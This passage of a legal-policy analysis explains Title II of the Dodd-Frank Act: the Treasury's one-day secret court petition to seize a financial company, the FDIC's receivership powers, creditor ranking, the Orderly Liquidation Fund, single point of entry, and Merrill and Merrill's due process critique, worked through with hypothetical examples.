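- The APA provides that later statutes do not displace it unless they do so expressly, and section 5382 does not mention it. The instruction to decide questions of law would then still apply.

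The company has the better argument on a pure question of law. If a judge concludes that Congress never gave the Secretary power over a certain kind of company, it would be strange to authorize the seizure because the Secretary's contrary reading was sensible. But *Loper Bright* did not end deference on facts or policy, and the Court accepted that Congress may let an agency fill in a definition. Congress did that here by letting the Federal Reserve decide which activities count as financial and the FDIC set the details of the 85 percent revenue test.

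Consider again the group with $20 billion in revenue, 82.5 percent of it financial. Suppose the Secretary reclassifies $700 million of software income as payment processing, raising the share to 86 percent. The company might object that the true amount is $400 million, which would make the share 84.5 percent. That is a factual dispute, and the judge will defer to any reasoned figure. If the company instead objects that selling software to banks is not a financial activity at all, the judge must decide what Congress left to the Federal Reserve and whether the Secretary stayed within the Federal Reserve's list.

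A judge can more plausibly settle such a legal question in a day than value a loan portfolio, because the relevant texts are public and nobody has to inspect the company's books. But few companies could raise the question. The definition clearly covers large bank holding companies, so the argument would mainly help mixed groups and newer kinds of financial business whose status under it is less clear.

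### The bar on restraining the receiver

Under section 210(e) of the Dodd-Frank Act, once the FDIC takes over as receiver, "no court may take any action to restrain or affect" the exercise of its powers, except as Title II itself provides. Anyone the receiver injures can seek only money damages. A creditor could not, for example, get a court order stopping the FDIC from selling a subsidiary, even if it offered to prove within a week that the price was far too low.

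The exceptions are narrow. The company may pursue its appeal, and a creditor whose claim the FDIC rejects may sue over that claim in the federal court for the district where the company has its principal place of business. Neither stops the FDIC from acting in the meantime, and section 5390 lets it transfer the company's assets and debts without anyone's consent.

Merrill considered whether a shareholder or creditor could get around these limits by filing a separate constitutional lawsuit just after the seizure. That timing would work for all sides, because the receiver's power to halt debt collection would already protect the company from a run. He concludes that section 210(e) appears to block at least some of these suits, such as one seeking to stop the receiver on the ground that Title II violates the Constitution's requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws. It might not block a challenge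 to the court proceeding that put the receiver in place, since its wording concerns what the receiver does afterwards.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical language in the statute governing the agency that took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The Court held that the bar protects the agency when it exercises its powers but not when it exceeds them. It then read those powers broadly and rejected the shareholders' claim that the agency had exceeded them. A court that followed *Collins* could stop the FDIC from acting beyond its authority under Title II, but could not block an authorized deal because its terms were bad.

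The bar also limits what a successful appeal can achieve. Suppose the D.C. Circuit rules after four months that the Secretary acted arbitrarily. The court could presumably cancel the authorization, since Title II provides for the appeal. But the statute contains no procedure for giving a company back, and by then the FDIC might have moved the healthy businesses elsewhere and sold some of them.

### A disputed valuation, hour by hour

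A hypothetical commercial lender has $400 billion of assets on its books and $380 billion of debts, which leaves $20 billion of capital. Its assets include $60 billion of loans secured by commercial property. The Treasury thinks these loans are worth 60 cents on the dollar, or $36 billion. That would cut total assets to $376 billion, $4 billion less than the lender owes, and the Secretary's petition relies on this shortfall alone.

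At 4:00 on Thursday afternoon, the Secretary telephones the chairman. The directors meet by video and refuse to consent, even though consenting would give them legal protection. At 6:00 the Secretary files the petition under seal. The timing suits the government because the 24 hours will end after the markets close on Friday, giving the FDIC the weekend to take control.

At 7:00 the judge holds a conference call. The company's lawyers ask for the Treasury's valuation model, and the judge orders the government to produce it by 9:00. The company's brief is due at 9:00 on Friday morning, and the hearing begins at noon.

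The property portfolio contains 3,000 loans. At ten minutes each, a full review would take 500 hours. Forty analysts starting at 9:00 in the evening would finish at 9:30 the next morning, half an hour after the brief is due. Forty people would also have reason to guess what was happening. The lawyers therefore check only the 300 largest loans, which ten analysts can do in five hours.

At about 2:00 in the morning, the analysts find a mistake. The Treasury used recent sales of office buildings to price every loan, but two-thirds of the portfolio, or $40 billion, is warehouse loans, and warehouses have held their value better. The company's appraiser accepts 60 cents on the dollar for the office loans but values the warehouse loans at 85 cents, which makes the portfolio worth $46 billion.

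| Valuation | Property loans | Total assets | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's books | $60 billion | $400 billion | $20 billion |
| The Treasury's petition | $36 billion | $376 billion | None; debts exceed assets by $4 billion |
| The company's appraiser | $46 billion | $386 billion | $6 billion |

The company files its brief at 9:00. The stock market opens half an hour later, and the company's traders begin an ordinary day's borrowing. The few executives who know about the case stay off the phone, because if a lender asked whether anything was wrong, they might commit a crime by answering truthfully or fraud by lying.

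At the noon hearing, the appraiser explains the $46 billion figure. The company cannot win just by showing that this estimate is better than the Treasury's, because the judge must uphold any reasoned valuation. Its lawyers therefore concentrate on the Treasury's mistake of pricing warehouses as offices. The Secretary's findings give no reason for doing so, and the explanation therefore does not fit the evidence.

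The government's lawyer replies that hardly any warehouses have sold lately and that office prices are a cautious substitute in a falling market. That might have been enough if the Secretary had given it as a reason. In ordinary administrative law, a court judges a decision on the reasons the official gave when making it, and lawyers may not supply new ones afterwards.

The hearing ends at 3:00, leaving the judge three hours to decide. If the findings had mentioned the shortage of warehouse sales, the judge would probably have to approve the petition even if they preferred the appraiser's figure. If the judge is still undecided at 6:00, the petition succeeds automatically.

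Merrill also suggests that a judge troubled by constitutional objections might suspend the proceedings for a few days to consider them. He acknowledges that the judge would in effect have to rewrite the statute before deciding whether it was unconstitutional. The government would appeal at once.

This judge rules at 5:15 that the valuation is arbitrary and gives the Secretary two pages of reasons. The company has won, but the Secretary files again at 9:00 that evening.

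The new petition explains the shortage of warehouse sales and values the warehouse loans at 70 cents on the dollar. It now puts the property portfolio at $40 billion, which makes the company's total assets exactly equal to its debts. This removes the earlier shortfall but leaves the company with no capital, which satisfies the capital test. The Secretary has also added a second ground. The company must repay $90 billion of short-term borrowing on Monday but has $35 billion in cash, and several lenders have indicated that they may not renew those loans.

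A company needs to meet only one of the four tests of default, so the new ground could succeed even if the judge rejects the valuation again. The lawyers spent Thursday night working on property prices. Now they have to show that lenders will renew $90 billion of loans, and they can't tell those lenders about the case.

The company might at least argue for more time. A second period of 24 hours would end at 9:00 on Saturday evening. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a period stated in hours that would end on a weekend continues until the same time on the next working day, unless a statute has its own method of counting. The judge would then have until 9:00 on Monday evening. The Treasury would answer that Congress meant 24 hours literally, because the procedure exists to let officials act before markets reopen. If the company won this argument and the judge used the extra time,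 Monday's repayments would fall due before the ruling, and missing any of them would help the Secretary prove that the company could not pay its debts.

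## What the FDIC does once it is receiver

Suppose the judge grants the second petition against the commercial lender at 9:00 on Saturday evening, and the Secretary appoints the FDIC. Section 5390 of the U.S. Code gives the FDIC every power that the company and its directors, officers and shareholders had. It can run the business in the company's name, collect what borrowers owe and hire outside firms to help. Shareholders and creditors lose all rights against the company's assets except the right to payment of their claims.

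The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver of a failing subsidiary without going to a judge. It and the Secretary need only jointly find that the subsidiary is in default or in danger of default, that seizing it would reduce serious harm to financial stability or the economy, and that doing so would help the liquidation. Insured banks, insurers and securities brokers are exempt. The text does not require the subsidiary to be a financial company, so the FDIC could apparently seize the failing software subsidiary of a lender already in receivership, even though the government could not have seized that subsidiary without first seizing the lender.

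### The duty to liquidate

Section 5390 of the U.S. Code directs the FDIC to liquidate the company and wind up its affairs. Title II does not allow the company to reorganize and try to stay in business, as a bankrupt company often can under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Section 5386, *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions*, adds that the FDIC must act for the country's financial stability and "not for the purpose of preserving the covered financial company", meaning the company for which the Secretary has made the required findings.

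Section 5386 also protects taxpayers. Shareholders receive nothing until the FDIC has paid all other claims and repaid any government loan, and unsecured creditors must bear losses according to their rank. According to a summary in the U.S. Code, the FDIC may not take ownership of the company or its subsidiaries. That rules out a rescue like AIG's, in which the government took almost 80 percent of the shares.

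The FDIC removes the managers and directors responsible for the failure. It can also recover two years' pay from any current or former senior executive or director who was "substantially responsible" for it, and pay from earlier years in cases of fraud. It can sue directors and officers for gross negligence. An executive who played a material part in a deal that caused the company heavy losses cannot buy its assets from the receiver.

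When it sells assets, the FDIC must try to get the highest present value, keep losses low, limit damage to the financial system and treat bidders fairly. These aims can conflict, since a slow sale of the lender's warehouse loans might raise more money but a quick one might calm the markets. The statute does not rank the aims, and courts cannot stop an authorized sale, so in practice the FDIC chooses between them.

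Two provisions help the FDIC sell quickly. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop a rival from bidding. If a merger requires an antitrust filing, the waiting period lasts no more than 15 days unless the antitrust agencies extend it.

### Holding counterparties in place

Many commercial contracts let one side terminate if the other becomes insolvent. For 90 days after the FDIC's appointment, most of the company's counterparties may not use such a clause without the FDIC's consent. A computer supplier, for example, could not cut off the company's systems merely because the government had seized the company. The FDIC may cancel any contract it considers burdensome, and it then owes the other side direct damages but nothing for lost profits.

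The pause is much shorter for derivatives, repurchase agreements and similar contracts. Lehman's counterparties could end such contracts at once, but under Title II counterparties must wait until 5:00 p.m. Eastern time on the business day after the FDIC's appointment. For the lender seized on Saturday evening, the FDIC has 44 hours, until Monday at 5:00 p.m.

In that time the FDIC must decide where each set of contracts will go. If it transfers any contract with a counterparty, it must transfer all the contracts with that counterparty and its affiliates to the same institution. Suppose the lender owes a bank $500 million on one swap, and the bank owes the lender $300 million on another. The FDIC cannot keep the $300 million swap and abandon the other, and if it transfers one, it must transfer both.

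Once the FDIC gives notice that it has moved the contracts, the bank can no longer use the seizure as grounds to end them. If the FDIC does not move them, the bank may close them out on Monday evening and sell any collateral. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many trades, may act sooner if the receiver misses a payment that their rules require.

### The bridge company

The FDIC usually transfers the contracts worth keeping to a bridge financial company, a temporary company that it charters. It appoints the company's board and chooses which of the failed firm's assets and debts the company will take. The debts transferred may not exceed the assets transferred, so the bridge company starts without the old firm's shortfall. The bridge company takes on no obligation to the old shareholders and pays no taxes. If the FDIC permits, it may operate without capital.

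A bridge company lasts two years, and the FDIC may extend that by one year up to three times. The company usually ends when a private buyer acquires it, merges with it or takes over its business. If no buyer appears, the FDIC must dissolve it.

Under section 5382 of the U.S. Code, the receivership ends after three years unless the FDIC's chair certifies to Congress that another year is necessary to get more for the assets or reduce losses, and to protect financial stability. A second one-year extension also requires the Treasury Secretary's agreement. After five years, the receivership may continue only to finish lawsuits in which the receiver is a party. Before it can continue, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators led by the Secretary, must decide that the litigation justifies the delay and that the FDIC did its best to finish on time. The receivership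 must then end within 90 days of the lawsuits' completion.

### Who gets paid, and when

The FDIC decides creditors' claims itself before any court does. Creditors get at least 90 days to file, and the FDIC then has 180 days to rule on each claim. If it misses that deadline, the claim counts as rejected. A creditor has 60 days from the rejection to sue.

A creditor that files a claim on the last day of a 90-day filing window could wait until about day 270 for a decision. Creditors with collateral can ask for a decision within 90 days if waiting would cause them irreparable injury. Creditors already suing the company when the FDIC becomes receiver can generally continue, but the court must pause the case for up to 90 days if the FDIC asks.

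Secured creditors keep their collateral, and Title II affects only the part of their claim that it does not cover. The FDIC ranks unsecured claims in this order:

1. The receiver's own administrative expenses.
2. Money owed to the United States.
3. Employees' recent wages, up to $11,725 each, a figure that the FDIC adjusts for inflation.
4. Recent contributions owed to employee benefit plans, up to a related limit.
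5. General and senior debts, such as ordinary bonds and suppliers' bills.
6. Subordinated debts, whose holders agreed to stand behind general creditors.
7. Pay owed to senior executives and directors.
8. Shareholders' claims.

A new lender can rank ahead of the whole list if the receiver cannot borrow from commercial sources without giving it priority.

### The liquidation floor

The FDIC may pay some creditors more than others of the same rank if this would raise the value of the assets, reduce losses on their sale or keep essential operations running. Under the liquidation floor, each creditor must still receive at least what it would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation of the company.

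Suppose a failed firm owes $50 billion to general creditors and nothing to anyone ranking above them. A Chapter 7 trustee would have raised $30 billion by selling everything piece by piece, or 60 cents on the dollar. The FDIC keeps the business together and raises $36 billion. It pays one supplier its full $1 billion because the bridge company cannot operate without it. That leaves $35 billion for the other $49 billion of debt, or about 71 cents on the dollar. The payment is lawful because the other creditors, though they get less than the supplier, still get more than their 60-cent minimum.

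If the FDIC had raised only $29 billion, it would have been $1 billion short of the floor even before favoring any creditor. It would have had to cover the shortfall, presumably by borrowing from the Treasury and charging other financial firms later.

Section 5390 uses the Chapter 7 amount as both the floor on a creditor's recovery and the FDIC's "maximum liability" to that creditor. On its face, this means a creditor in the example could insist on 60 cents but not on 71. The FDIC could not give the difference to shareholders, who come last, but it would have some freedom in dividing it among creditors.

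The floor is also hypothetical, because no Chapter 7 sale takes place. Someone must estimate what bidders would have paid during a panic, and a pessimistic estimate lowers the floor. A creditor who thinks a Chapter 11 reorganization would have returned 75 cents on the dollar is not guaranteed that amount.

### The Orderly Liquidation Fund

A failed firm may own good assets but lack the cash to keep operating. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund. The Senate dropped the $50 billion fund in the earlier bill, so the Orderly Liquidation Fund collects no money from the industry in advance. Section 5384 of the U.S. Code lets the FDIC use the borrowed money to lend to the company or its subsidiaries, buy their assets or guarantee their debts.

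The law caps this borrowing for each firm. During the first 30 days, the limit is 10 percent of the firm's total consolidated assets on its latest financial statement. After that, it is 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The higher limit can apply sooner if the FDIC finishes the valuation early.

The commercial lender has $400 billion of assets on its books, so the first limit on the FDIC's borrowing is $40 billion. On Monday the lender must repay $90 billion but has $35 billion in cash, and the FDIC cannot borrow enough to cover the $55 billion gap.

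Suppose the FDIC completes its valuation on Sunday and puts the assets at $386 billion. If other lenders hold $286 billion of them as collateral, presumably only $100 billion is available for repayment. The new limit is then $90 billion, which covers the gap.

| Limit | How it is calculated | Amount | Enough for Monday's $55 billion gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10% of $400 billion | $40 billion | No |
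| Once the FDIC has valued the assets | 90% of $100 billion | $90 billion | Yes |

Under the first limit, the lender's books determine how much the FDIC may borrow, even though the Treasury seized the lender because those books overstated its assets.

The FDIC can also get around the shortage by issuing guarantees, which count toward the cap only at their expected cost. If it guarantees $55 billion of renewed loans and expects to lose $2 billion on them, it uses $2 billion of its limit. The FDIC can therefore take on much more risk than the cap suggests, particularly if it underestimates its losses.

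The Secretary must approve a liquidation plan before the FDIC can use the Fund. To borrow under the higher limit, the FDIC must also agree with the Secretary on a repayment schedule and send that schedule to Congress within 30 days of receiving money. The interest rate must exceed the average rate on comparable corporate debt, which gives the bridge company a reason to switch to private lenders as soon as they will lend to it.

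If selling the firm's assets does not raise enough to repay the Treasury, the FDIC must charge others to cover the rest within 60 months, though it can extend that period to avoid serious harm to the financial system. It first charges creditors who received more than the liquidation alone would have paid them, but it exempts payments that kept essential operations going, so the supplier in the earlier example would keep its money. It then charges large financial companies, mainly bank holding companies and others with at least $50 billion in assets, with higher rates for bigger and riskier firms.

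Taxpayers provide the cash but should not bear the final loss. Regulators may instead charge it to competitors that had nothing to do with the failure, possibly while those competitors are recovering from the same crisis. The statute softens this by requiring regulators to consider economic conditions when they set the charges.

### Single point of entry

Title II leaves the FDIC to work out how to apply these powers to a bank with thousands of contracts in dozens of countries. The FDIC's strategy, which it first published in 2013, is called "single point of entry". Its *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes how the strategy would work for the eight American banking groups that regulators consider most important to the global financial system.

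The FDIC would seize only the parent company, whose main assets are its shares in the operating businesses. It would move those shares to a bridge company and leave the parent's shareholders and bondholders in the receivership. The bank, the securities broker and the foreign subsidiaries would open as usual, and their depositors and trading partners would be dealing with companies that had not failed.

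Suppose a parent company owns subsidiaries worth $150 billion and owes bondholders $100 billion, leaving $50 billion for shareholders. Losses of $70 billion then reduce the subsidiaries' value to $80 billion. After moving the subsidiaries to the bridge, the FDIC restructures the group, selling some businesses and closing others. Eventually it gives the bondholders new securities in the surviving business in exchange for their claims. If that business is still worth $80 billion, the bondholders recover 80 cents on the dollar and the old shareholders get nothing.

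This depends on the parent having enough long-term debt to absorb the loss. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 requires the eight groups to issue such debt and restricts short-term borrowing and derivatives at the parent. Holders of ten-year bonds cannot demand their money back during a crisis. Rules adopted the same year also made the groups write pauses into their derivatives contracts, because a foreign court might not enforce the pause in Title II.

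The FDIC expects to replace the most senior leaders, keep other key staff and take at least nine months to finish the process. Any company that emerges should be smaller and easier to close. This process fits the duty to liquidate only because the law applies that duty to the seized parent company, which ceases to exist while most of its business continues under new owners.

Single point of entry is less useful for other firms. The *Overview* says that an ordinary bank receivership is generally a better fit for large regional banks, the kind that failed in 2023, because most of their business sits inside the bank itself. The strategy can also be used outside Title II. By 2019 all eight large groups had chosen it for their bankruptcy plans, although a bankruptcy court could not offer them the Fund.

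Nobody has tried single point of entry on a large American group. ABA Banking Journal (2024) quotes Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, as conceding that until the agency succeeds "there will be questions as to whether it can be done." Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, published a critical assessment titled *FDIC Plan to Resolve GSIBs Fails to Answer Many Key Questions* (2024). An American Banker opinion piece, *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, points to the publicly supported rescues of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. Those rescues are good evidence that officials prefer public support when they are frightened, but weaker evidence about whether single point of entry would work if officials used it.

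The *Overview* does not bind even the FDIC, because its strategy is agency policy and not part of the statute. Travis Hill, who has since succeeded Gruenberg, and his board could replace the strategy without asking Congress.

### How Lehman might have fared

In 2011 the FDIC published a study of what would have happened if Title II had existed when Lehman failed. In the study's scenario, officials spent months preparing, examined Lehman's books and invited bids before the seizure. A buyer then took over most of the business.

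The calculation started with about $210 billion of assets at Lehman's parent company and assumed a loss of $40 billion. Shareholders and subordinated creditors would have absorbed the first $35 billion. The remaining $5 billion would have fallen on general creditors with claims of about $175 billion, so they would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar. Estimates at the time suggested they would get about 20 cents in bankruptcy.

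Critics objected that the study relied on hindsight. In September 2008 no buyer took the whole company, and Barclays, the most likely buyer, could not get the British regulator's approval in time. The result also depends on the assumed loss. If the loss had been $80 billion, general creditors would have borne $45 billion of it and recovered about 74 cents on the dollar.

A fairer comparison would give the bankruptcy court the same months of planning, which would have helped because Lehman filed with almost no preparation. Under either system, early planning might have achieved much of what the study credits to Title II. Title II could still have added the pause on derivatives and a government loan, neither of which Lehman had in bankruptcy.

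Lehman's estate also did better than people expected in 2011. The parent company's senior creditors recovered more than 40 cents on the dollar, though they waited many years for some of it. Part of the improvement came from holding assets until markets recovered, which a quick sale in 2008 would have prevented. Even so, the recovery was far below the 97 cents the FDIC estimated it could have paid promptly, and well below the 74 cents its method gives when the assumed loss is doubled.

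## Whether the secret hearing satisfies due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's property "without due process of law". Normally the government must tell the owner what it intends to do and give them a chance to contest it before an impartial decision-maker. Merrill and Merrill argue that Title II gives the company too little of this protection and gives its creditors and shareholders almost none. They made the argument in the draft attached to Merrill's 2013 testimony and, a little more cautiously, in their 2014 article.

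### Who loses property, and what hearing they get

Anyone who brings a due process claim must first have property at stake. Merrill and Merrill think nearly everyone with an interest in a seized company would. Money and shares are property, and so is a creditor's claim, even one without collateral. Officers and directors have property in their jobs if they hold unexpired contracts, but not if the company can dismiss them at any time.

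The Supreme Court treats notice as a separate requirement. The government must usually send a letter, or something equally effective, to every affected person whose name and address it can reasonably find. A financial company has its main creditors' addresses on file, yet under Title II anyone who told them about the petition would risk prison.

The company receives notice but has at most a day to respond. The 2013 draft calls it "impossible to imagine" that this is enough time for a defense, and the published article says "hard to imagine". The draft quotes Scott's statement that the Act "squeezes pre-seizure due process down to the vanishing point". It concedes in a footnote that a judge might settle some questions in a day if the evidence is ready, such as whether a company is about to file for bankruptcy. But a dispute over whether losses will exhaust the company's capital could involve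 hundreds of accounting questions and expert witnesses on both sides.

A judge never reviews five of the Secretary's seven findings. The draft compared this with welfare, where the Supreme Court requires a hearing before officials cut off benefits. The published article drops the comparison and relies on the broader principle that officials ordinarily may not take property by a decision no court can review. This is the better argument, because the welfare ruling depended on the fact that recipients might have nothing else to live on, and few bank shareholders are in that position.

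Merrill and Merrill accept that some of the five findings, such as the expected harm to financial stability, are judgments best left to an expert agency. Other findings are matters of fact. If the Secretary wrote that a regulator had ordered the company to convert its convertible debt, and no such order existed, no court would have the power under Title II to correct the mistake. Merrill and Merrill also think Title II would very likely be unconstitutional if "arbitrary and capricious" review left the judge unable to correct legal errors. Courts prefer to read statutes in ways that keep them valid, so a company has one more reason to argue that the phrase covers legal errors.

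No full hearing follows the seizure, and the company's appeal covers the same two findings. A creditor can sue over the amount or rank of its own claim but cannot argue that the seizure was unjustified. The published article, unlike the draft, gives the example of a creditor who believes that a reorganization in bankruptcy would have paid more. That creditor has lost something of value but cannot bring the loss before a judge.

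### Seizing first in an emergency

The government's best reply starts with cases where the Supreme Court let officials act first and hold a hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, and the warehouse company demanded a hearing first. The Court held that the city did not have to leave dangerous food in storage while waiting for a hearing.

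*Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) is closer to Title II. A federal agency had put a savings and loan association under a conservator without a prior hearing. Justice Jackson called this a "drastic procedure" but accepted it because of "the impossibility of preserving credit during an investigation". A large financial company that depends on short-term lenders could also lose its credit during an investigation. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let the FDIC suspend an indicted bank president before hearing his side.

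These cases suggest that Congress could have let the Secretary seize a company with no advance hearing, so the government could argue that the 24-hour hearing is more than the Constitution requires. Merrill and Merrill accept that officials may sometimes seize first, but they reply that the Court has almost always approved this only when a prompt hearing followed.

| Case or statute | What officials may do first | The hearing that follows |
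|---|---|---|
| *North American Cold Storage* | Destroy food they think unfit | The owner can sue, and those who destroyed the food must prove to a jury that it was unfit |
| *Fahey* | Put a savings association under a conservator | A hearing within days, with a detailed statement of the reasons, by Merrill and Merrill's account |
| *Mallen* | Suspend an indicted bank officer | A hearing within 30 days of a request and a decision within another 60 |
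| Title II | Liquidate a financial company after a one-day hearing | An appeal by the company on two findings |

In each of the three older cases, the owner or officer could later contest the reason for the government's action. For example, a jury would decide whether the poultry was rotten. In a Title II appeal, the court decides only whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for two findings, and it would normally work from the record the parties could assemble in a day.

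*Mallen* had another safeguard that Title II lacks. Before the FDIC acted, a grand jury had found probable cause to charge the bank president, so someone outside the agency had already examined the accusation. The nearest equivalent in Title II is the vote of the two agency boards, and the President can probably dismiss one board's members at will.

In *Fahey*, Jackson also thought that the savings association had asked for a federal charter, which came with the risk of a takeover, and could not enjoy the charter and then attack its conditions. Later courts argued similarly that the government has good reason to move quickly when a bank whose deposits it guarantees fails, and that the bank accepted the risk of a quick takeover in return for the guarantee. Merrill and Merrill answer that a nonbank company gets neither a federal charter nor insurance for its customers' money, and that Congress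 wrote Title II to end any expectation of a bailout.

Their answer works for an independent securities firm or a large consumer lender, but less well for the eight banking groups for which the FDIC has planned most carefully. Those groups own insured banks, and their parent companies operate under Federal Reserve supervision. A court could reasonably conclude that a company that chose to own an insured bank accepted some risk of summary seizure. The government could not extend this argument to every financial company merely because Title II was already law when the company did business, since the same reasoning would excuse any unfair procedure that a statute had already authorized.

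### Whether money can repair the loss

The government would also argue that Title II takes only financial assets. If the seizure proves unlawful, the government can pay creditors, shareholders and dismissed executives what they lost, with interest. Courts generally refuse to stop an official's action when a later payment would fully compensate the injured person.

Merrill and Merrill agree that this would defeat an owner who objected only to the price. They think it fails when the owner denies that the government had any right to liquidate the company, because a liquidated company "cannot be put back together again". They compare this owner to a homeowner who claims that the state is taking the house for a purely private purpose. A judge has to decide that claim before the demolition, since the Constitution forbids such a taking even with compensation.

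For someone who holds a thousand shares in a large company, though, money is a very good substitute. But Title II may not let the shareholder collect any. The Act limits claims against the receiver to damages "determined in accordance with this title". A shareholder could instead sue the United States under an older statute, the Tucker Act, for taking property without compensation, and Merrill and Merrill think Title II may not bar such a suit.

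If the FDIC liquidated the commercial lender whose appraiser found $6 billion of remaining capital, and the shareholders received nothing, they might sue for that amount. To decide what their shares were worth, a court would have to value the property loans as of the day of the seizure. That court would have months to consider much of the dispute that the first judge had to settle overnight.

The government could argue that a suit for compensation is the later hearing that due process requires. *North American Cold Storage* gives that argument some support, because an owner whose poultry had been destroyed could also recover only money. But the officials in that case had to prove that they were right, whereas the shareholders would have to prove what they had lost, probably years later. Compensation would also not help a director who wanted to keep the company in business.

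### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Courts usually decide how much process a person is owed by applying a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping disability benefits. A judge weighs:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far additional or substitute safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

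The 2013 draft applies these factors to Title II. The company, its shareholders and its directors have the strongest private interests, because a receivership means liquidation and every director loses their seat. Creditors have a weaker case, since they can sue over their claims and the liquidation floor protects part of what they are owed. A court might consider an officer's complaint premature until the FDIC finds that officer responsible for the failure and removes them.

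The risk of a mistake varies with the ground for the seizure. It is small if the company has already filed for bankruptcy and large if the petition depends on the value of 3,000 property loans.

The government's interest is in preventing a financial crisis. If a judge compares one company's interest with the whole economy's, the company will lose. Merrill and Merrill point out that *Mathews* calls for a narrower comparison, between the benefit of one more safeguard and the burden it would impose. A judge might ask, for instance, whether the company should get a second day to prepare while the case stays secret.

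A hypothetical example shows how hard that question is. Suppose a mistaken seizure would cost the lender's shareholders $6 billion, and a second day would cut the chance of a mistake from 20 percent to 10 percent. The extra day is worth $600 million to them. If a panic would cost the country $2 trillion, the day costs more than it is worth if it raises the chance of a panic by more than 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and Merrill and Merrill admit that a court has no meaningful way to do it.

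A full hearing after the seizure is much easier to justify. By then the receiver controls the company and has stopped most creditors from collecting, so publicity does far less damage. The main drawback is that buyers and lenders may hesitate to deal with the bridge company while a judge could still give the business back. That is a real burden on the FDIC, but a much smaller one than the risk of starting a panic. *Mathews* allows for substitute safeguards as well as extra ones, so a court can compare Title II with this alternative, and the comparison weakens the government's case.

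Even so, a judge who receives a petition might not reject it. Merrill told the House committee that he could not imagine the Supreme Court approving a liquidation with so little notice and chance to object. But a draft attached to his testimony predicts that courts choosing between unfairness and economic disaster "will likely acquiesce in patent unfairness". That prediction seems more realistic for the night of the petition, because the Treasury can write its briefs months ahead, including the banking and public health cases, while the company's lawyers may first see those briefs that evening.

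Law professors Baird and Morrison (2011), who compared Title II with the Bankruptcy Code, considered potential constitutional objections to Title II and found them unpersuasive, according to a footnote in Mondaq's *Will Dodd Frank Act End Up in Supreme Court*.

### What review a closed bank actually gets

Merrill and Merrill's contrast between Title II and bank law depends on how much a court can do for a bank after regulators close it. The 2013 draft describes the court's review as "de novo as to both fact and law", so the judge decides every question afresh, without deferring to the regulators. The draft's explanation is that regulators who close a bank leave no administrative record in the ordinary sense, so the court would have to make its own.

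Four months before Merrill testified, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had handled such a case quite differently when it ruled on the closure of a Colorado savings bank in *United Western Bank v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2013). The same court would hear any Title II petition. The bank had made a profit for 16 straight years before the financial crisis and then lost at least $152 million. Its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, put it into receivership on January 21, 2011, and the bank sued four weeks later. The Comptroller became the defendant when his agency absorbed the regulator that July.

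Both sides agreed that the judge could set the seizure aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that most earlier rulings supported this standard, including *James Madison Ltd. v. Ludwig* (1996), which Merrill and Merrill's draft lists among its examples of after-seizure review. She worked from an agency record of more than 4,000 pages and put the burden of proof on the bank.

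The bank and the regulator disagreed about whether the bank could have survived a withdrawal by its largest depositors. The regulator calculated that the bank could raise at most $766.3 million, while those depositors might demand $848 million. The bank replied that it had found another $27.5 million, but that still left it $54.2 million short. The depositors had promised to wait only if the bank soon raised new capital, and its plan to raise it required concessions that the regulator had already refused.

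The bank's basic complaint was that a little more time would have saved it. The judge wrote "Maybe," but held that this did not matter because the regulator's decision was reasonable on the record. Her ruling, which upheld the decision on all three of the regulator's grounds, came more than two years after the seizure.

The draft therefore overstated what a closed bank can expect. The ruling also helps the government, because a court could hardly strike down Title II for its deferential standard without casting doubt on how courts have reviewed bank closures for decades.

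United Western still got a far better hearing than Title II offers. It argued in open court and could raise errors of law. It had 14 months between filing suit and asking for judgment, and it won an order requiring the agency to hand over documents left out of the original record. Any one of the regulator's three grounds would have justified the seizure, yet the judge examined all of them. Under Title II the Secretary needs all seven findings, but the judge may examine only two of them.

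The bank also had plenty of warning. Its regulator criticized its finances after an examination that began in March 2009, made it sign an agreement to raise capital that December, and issued a formal order in June 2010. In *James Madison*, the appeals court observed that troubled banks usually learn of regulators' concerns this way, long before a seizure. Merrill and Merrill doubt that every nonbank company would get such warnings, and they cite the law professor David Zaring's finding that 21 banks closed in 2009 without prior notice from the agency. In any case, warnings to a company's managers do not reach its creditors.

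### Restoring the House model

Merrill and Merrill want Congress to return to the procedure in the House bill. The Secretary would appoint the receiver without going to a judge first, and the company could then bring a full challenge in open court.

This would very probably satisfy due process, because courts have accepted seizure followed by review for banks since *Fahey*. It would also let the government settle the constitutional question before a crisis. According to the summary of Merrill and Merrill's article, a challenge is unlikely to succeed until officials try to use Title II, and by then the litigation could worsen the panic that the seizure was meant to prevent.

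Restoring the House text would not give everyone a hearing. Merrill told the committee that any interested party could challenge the receiver under that text. But according to the draft, the Administration's bill, which the House largely followed, gave the right to sue to the seized company. Creditors and shareholders would then depend on former directors who might have no money for lawyers and no wish to fight. Congress would have to give creditors and shareholders their own right to sue, or at least to take part.

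A larger weakness, which Merrill and Merrill acknowledge, is that courts rarely undo a receivership, because the FDIC has usually sold the business by the time a court could rule. The House model would also remove the only protection that applies while the company is still whole. In the earlier example, the FDIC would already have been running the lender when its lawyers found the Treasury's mistake about the warehouses.

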